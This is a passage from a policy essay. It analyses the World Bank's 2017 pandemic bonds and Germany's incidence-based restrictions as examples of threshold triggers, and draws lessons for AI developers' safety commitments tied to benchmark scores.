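The RKI published Germany's incidence, but the counts came from local health offices whose own districts faced the restrictions. A district that wanted to keep its shops open had a reason to test less or report slowly. There seems to be no documented case of a district falsifying its figures to escape the emergency brake, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour, because a decision to test less looks the same as a shortage of tests or staff. The corrections in Bremen and the late reports from Saxony seem to have had innocent causes.

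Hospital admission counts are harder to manipulate than case counts, since a hospital can't easily turn away people who are struggling to breathe. Nothing suggests that Austin's hospitals distorted their admission counts. They could still affect the rule through their estimate of how many beds they could spare, which only they could make.

The most serious suspicion in Germany was that some hospitals underreported their intensive-care beds to get money. From November 2020, hospitals could receive compensation for postponing operations if their district's incidence was above 70 and less than a quarter of its intensive-care beds were free. The RKI told the health ministry in January 2021 that some hospitals appeared to be reporting fewer beds than they had, and the federal auditors made this public in June. Hospital representatives rejected the charge, and nobody has established whether or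 how often it happened.

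## The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In June 2017 the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, sold bonds whose buyers would lose money if outbreak figures met a formula written into the contract. The money they lost would go to some of the world's poorest countries. Officials in Germany and Austin could change their alert levels when the numbers stopped making sense, but the bond contract did not allow such adjustments.

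The bonds were part of the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which the Bank designed after an Ebola outbreak that began in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Help had come slowly, and the delay raised the cost of responding. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, cites estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. A payment of $45 million would have been nine times the amount needed in the first month, but less than a tenth of the $490 million needed four months later.

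### Who paid whom

Investors bought $320 million of bonds in two classes. The safer Class A paid interest of 6.5 percentage points above Libor, then the standard benchmark rate, and Class B paid 11.1 points above it (World Bank, 2017). Japan and Germany funded the premiums. If no outbreak met the formula, investors would get their money back in July 2020. If one did, the Bank would give out some or all of that money as grants. Swaps, contracts that paid out on the same conditions, added $105 million of cover, for a total of $425 million.

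The formula used WHO's published figures. AIR Worldwide, a firm that models catastrophes, did the calculation, and its decisions were final and binding on the Bank and the investors. AIR had also estimated the bonds' risk for the sale.

WHO was an external publisher in that it owed nothing under the contract, but it was not fully independent. It helped choose the triggers, sat on the facility's steering body without a vote, and was one of the organisations that could receive the money. No one seems to have accused it of manipulating the figures, but people would be suspicious of an AI benchmark whose publisher received a grant whenever a model crossed the threshold.

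### The formula

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that belong to the Bank's two main lending arms
- confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all reported cases, including suspected ones
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each
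- cases in the member countries were growing exponentially, by AIR's calculation

A payout for pandemic flu required at least 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days. Only Class B covered Ebola, and the Ebola payout rose in steps with the number of deaths. At 250 deaths, investors would lose 30% of the class, or $45 million including the swaps, and by the time deaths neared 1,400, they would lose 60%, or $90 million. Any Ebola payout also required at least 20 deaths in a second country and a high enough growth rate for the outbreak.

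The two outbreaks that tested the contract went as follows:

| Condition | Ebola in the DRC, from August 2018 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve weeks | Over by late 2018 | Over on 23 March 2020 |
| Deaths | Past 250 by December 2018 | Past 2,500, the Class A level, by late February 2020 |
| Second country | Never met | Met around the end of February, in Iran |
| Growth | No finding that led to a payout | Met on 31 March |
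| Paid by bonds and swaps | Nothing | $195.84 million |

### Ebola stays on one side of the border

The outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) killed almost 2,300 people. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a market news service's running record of the bonds, notes that deaths had passed the level for a 30% payout by December 2018. In June 2019 the virus reached Uganda, where a few people died, far short of the 20 required.

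The condition worked as intended, in a sense, because the bonds were for outbreaks that spread across borders. But whether an outbreak crosses a border is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Ebola can kill thousands of people without leaving a country as large as the DRC, and the payout becomes less likely the better a neighbour contains the cases that do cross. The Center for Global Development adds that more people may have died in Uganda than anyone recorded. *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) reports that investors had asked whether bodies carried over a border would count.

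The formula would have suited the previous epidemic much better because that one had spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, but a trigger that fits a past disaster can easily miss the next. A Bank official told Reuters at the launch that the facility could have released about $100 million by July 2014, three months before large sums actually arrived (Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017)).

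### COVID-19 and the growth condition

Under the bonds' terms, the COVID-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China told WHO about the new disease. Most of the conditions for a payout held by the end of February. On 2 March, some bids for Class B bonds were as low as 5 cents on the dollar, down from about 50 cents the week before. Investors evidently expected to lose nearly everything, but the contract's waiting period still had three weeks left.

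The wait ended on 23 March. AIR then needed two more weeks of data and a few days for calculations, so it could not report before 9 April, as Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond?* had worked out in advance. AIR reported that growth was not exponential, by which time COVID-19 had killed around 100,000 people.

Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet* explains that the calculation combined cases from all the Bank's borrowing countries, including China, and that China's decline outweighed the growth elsewhere. As a simplified example, suppose China's new cases fall from 10,000 a week to 1,000 while those in the other countries rise from 500 to 4,000. The total falls by more than half, although weekly cases outside China have grown eightfold. The credit-rating firm DBRS Morningstar (2020) pointed out that the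 calculation covered the previous 12 weeks, so China's early surge still dominated it.

AIR's second report, dated 16 April, found that the growth condition had been met since 31 March. Class B lost everything, $150 million including its swaps. Class A lost a sixth, the most it could lose to a coronavirus, which added $45.84 million. On 27 April the facility divided the money among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. It had transferred all of it by the end of September, nine months after the outbreak began.

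### Bargaining over the level

Investors accept a higher risk of loss only for a higher rate of interest. According to Artemis, AIR's model put Class B's chance of some loss at 9.4% and its expected loss at 7.7% of the money invested. For Class A, the figures were 4.9% and 3.6%. If these are yearly figures, as is usual for such bonds, the expected payout on the $425 million of cover was about $21 million a year. Donors paid about $36 million a year for the cover.

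Class B's interest above Libor was about 1.4 times its expected loss. If the Bank had loosened the conditions so that the bonds paid out earlier, and this had doubled the expected loss to 15.5%, the interest above Libor would have risen to about 22% at the same ratio. Donors would then have had to pay twice as much for the same cover or accept half as much cover for the same budget.

Delay also helped investors because many outbreaks die out within three months and would cost them nothing. It protected them from false alarms too. The Center for Global Development suggests that 12 weeks may be how long the designers thought they needed to be sure. But Olga Jonas, an economist who worked at the Bank for more than 30 years, told Alloway that the triggers "had to be late" and complicated to make a payout less likely.

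Investors don't deserve all the blame. They wanted far more bonds than the Bank had to sell, which let the Bank pay less interest than it had first offered and raise the sale from a minimum of about $100 million to $320 million. The Bank might have used this demand to get an earlier trigger instead, but by then the formula was part of the offer. The Bank also hoped to create a new market in pandemic risk, and a formula that investors liked served that aim even when it delayed payouts. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* criticizes the facility for never making clear whether creating this market mattered more than getting money out at the right time.

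The countries that would suffer from a late payout had little say. They didn't pay the premiums, and only donor governments had votes on the steering body. An AI trigger negotiated between developers and a government could go wrong in much the same way, since most of the people at risk would not take part in the negotiations.

Compromise on a trigger is especially harmful when the indicator grows exponentially. In the earlier example of METR's time horizon, a safeguard had to work before models reached 40 hours, and the 7.5-month lag put the trigger at 11 hours. Suppose developers hold out for 40 and the two sides settle near the midpoint, at about 25. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes almost five months to grow from 11 hours to 25, so the compromise gives up about two-thirds of the time needed to build the safeguard.

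### The critics and the Bank

*Pandemic bonds* (Jonas, 2019), published in *Nature* during the Ebola outbreak, argued that the scheme had drained potential resources from the DRC. Two months later, *Pandemic emergency financing facility* (Brim and Wenham, 2019), published in the *BMJ*, argued that it served private interests at the expense of global health security. By then, investors had collected interest for two years and lost nothing, while the deadliest Ebola outbreak since the West African one continued. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jonas as saying, before the COVID-19 payout, that the scheme "waits for people to die."

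The charge of profiteering looks weaker after April 2020, when bondholders lost $132.5 million, more than the $96 million in interest that Alloway says investors had earned. But Class A holders probably still came out ahead, because 6.5% a year for nearly three years, even before adding Libor, is slightly more than the sixth they lost.

The Bank's defence rests partly on the facility's other half, a "cash window" of donated money that the steering body could spend at its discretion. The window paid $11.4 million for a smaller Ebola outbreak in the DRC in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019. The $50 million was slightly more than the $45 million the bonds and swaps would have paid at 250 deaths, but well below the $90 million at stake by June 2019. The steering body also released money cautiously. In February 2019 it approved up to $20 million but released only half, and planned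 to meet a month later to decide on the rest (World Bank's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility approves up to US$ 20 million contribution* (2019)).

The Bank points out that when the formula was met for COVID-19, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, and implies that the money came early for them. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges the delay by events in Italy or New York. But the count is from 31 March, four weeks before the facility allocated any money, and countries that can hardly test will report few cases. Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting* describes the first refusal as a predictable result of depending on those countries' ability to count cases.

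The Bank also notes that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84 million. That result is little evidence that the purchase was wise. The Center for Global Development compares it to winning the lottery, which doesn't make the ticket a good bet. The Center objects that the Bank didn't need insurance, and Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, compared the scheme to insuring his toaster. In eight of the previous nine years, the Bank's yearly spending had changed by more than the bonds' maximum payout, and the Bank had committed about $10 billion of new money against COVID-19 before the bonds paid anything.

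### No second issue

In 2019 the Bank was preparing a second set of bonds. Artemis (2019) expected the preparations to include checking whether different triggers would have worked better for Ebola. The Bank dropped the plan in 2020, announced this in a single line on its website, and let the insurance end when the bonds matured that July.

Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argues for improving the scheme instead, and a group of lawyers proposed letting public-spirited investors vote on each payout rather than using a formula. Some similar contracts work faster. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance pool announced its payment within hours because the trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments record at once. Deaths from a new disease take much longer to appear in published figures.

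The newer Pandemic Fund (2025), which the Bank hosts, uses a review threshold. When WHO declares an international health emergency, the fund's board considers whether to pay. allAfrica (2026) reports that the board approved grants this way after WHO declared an emergency over another Ebola outbreak on 17 May 2026. For COVID-19, such a rule would have prompted a decision on 30 January 2020, 11 weeks before AIR's second report. It would have helped the DRC much less, because WHO, which has discretion over when to declare an emergency, didn't do so there until July 2019, almost a year into the outbreak.

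### What the contract bought

The bonds paid out on the first report that showed every condition had been met, in the middle of a financial crisis, when investors would have been glad to keep their money. The investors didn't have to be persuaded, because the Bank had held their cash since 2017 and an outside firm made the decision. Bondholders could not back out, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause when the promise became inconvenient, and xAI could delete its limit on dishonesty.

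The same rigidity stopped the Bank from collecting on 9 April, when hardly anyone doubted that COVID-19 was the kind of disaster the bonds were meant to cover. It also ruled out a payout for Ebola, however many people died in the DRC. Investors would not have accepted a contract that left such decisions to the Bank, so the terms had to cover every case in advance, and the prospectus ran to 386 pages. Since all the conditions had to hold at once, each extra one could only make a payout later or less likely. The Federal Reserve's 2020 guidance on interest rates had the same fault.

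An AI developer could copy the useful part by depositing money with a trustee, who would give it away if a published score crossed a set level and an auditor found no working safeguard. That would make the promise expensive to break, but it wouldn't produce the safeguard, and a rich enough company might prefer to lose the deposit. The contract would also need something like the cash window, with people who have the authority and money to act on a danger the formula doesn't cover.
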